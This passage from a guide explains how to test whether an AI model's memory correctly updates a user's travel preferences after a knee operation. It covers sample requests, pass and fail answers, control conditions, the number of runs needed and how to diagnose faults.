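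A builder can combine these lessons in a short test. The test history contains the January remark, the thirty bookings and the August question about exercises after a knee operation, scattered among unrelated conversations. It also shows that before the operation the user walked 25 minutes to the station and took the cheapest hotel room, whatever the floor. In a new conversation, she then makes three requests without mentioning her knee.

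| Request | Answer that fails | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A train to Lyon on Friday morning | The 39-euro connection with two changes, with no alternative | The direct train for 59 euros, or both trains side by side |
| When to leave home for it | A time that assumes the 25-minute walk | A time by tram or taxi, or a question about how she wants to get there |
| A cheap hotel room near the conference | The fourth floor of a building without a lift | A low floor or a building with a lift, still at a modest price |

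The booking tests the belief that the assistant is most likely to correct. The walk and the hotel floor test whether the correction has spread. An assistant that has only replaced "fine with changes" with "wants direct trains" will get the booking right but the walk and the hotel floor wrong.

The builder should run the same requests under four conditions:

- with the full history;
- with no memory, to see how good the default answers are;
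- with the history but without any mention of an operation, where the cheap connection, the walk and the fourth floor are the right answers;
- with a history in which her brother had the operation, where her own preferences should also stay as they were.

The repair works if the assistant passes under the first condition at least as often as it does with no memory, and still follows her old preferences under the last two. Because a language model's answers vary, one run per condition isn't enough. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and 60 with a rate of up to 5%.

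If the assistant fails, the builder can find the faulty step by checking the store, the prompt and the draft in turn. If the January entry is still active, the system failed to detect that it was out of date. If the system has retired the entry but the prompt still presents it as current, the fault is probably in the search, as with Graphiti. If the prompt contains only current beliefs and the booking still has two changes, checking the draft against recent updates may help. The builder should also look for other copies of the old belief, since a profile summary or an adapter can preserve it after the list of entries is correct.

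A final run adds a message from November in which she mentions a weekend hiking in the mountains. The assistant should consider cheap connections again, and show her both trains if it is unsure. Once she confirms that changing trains is fine again, it should restore the January entry instead of relearning the preference.
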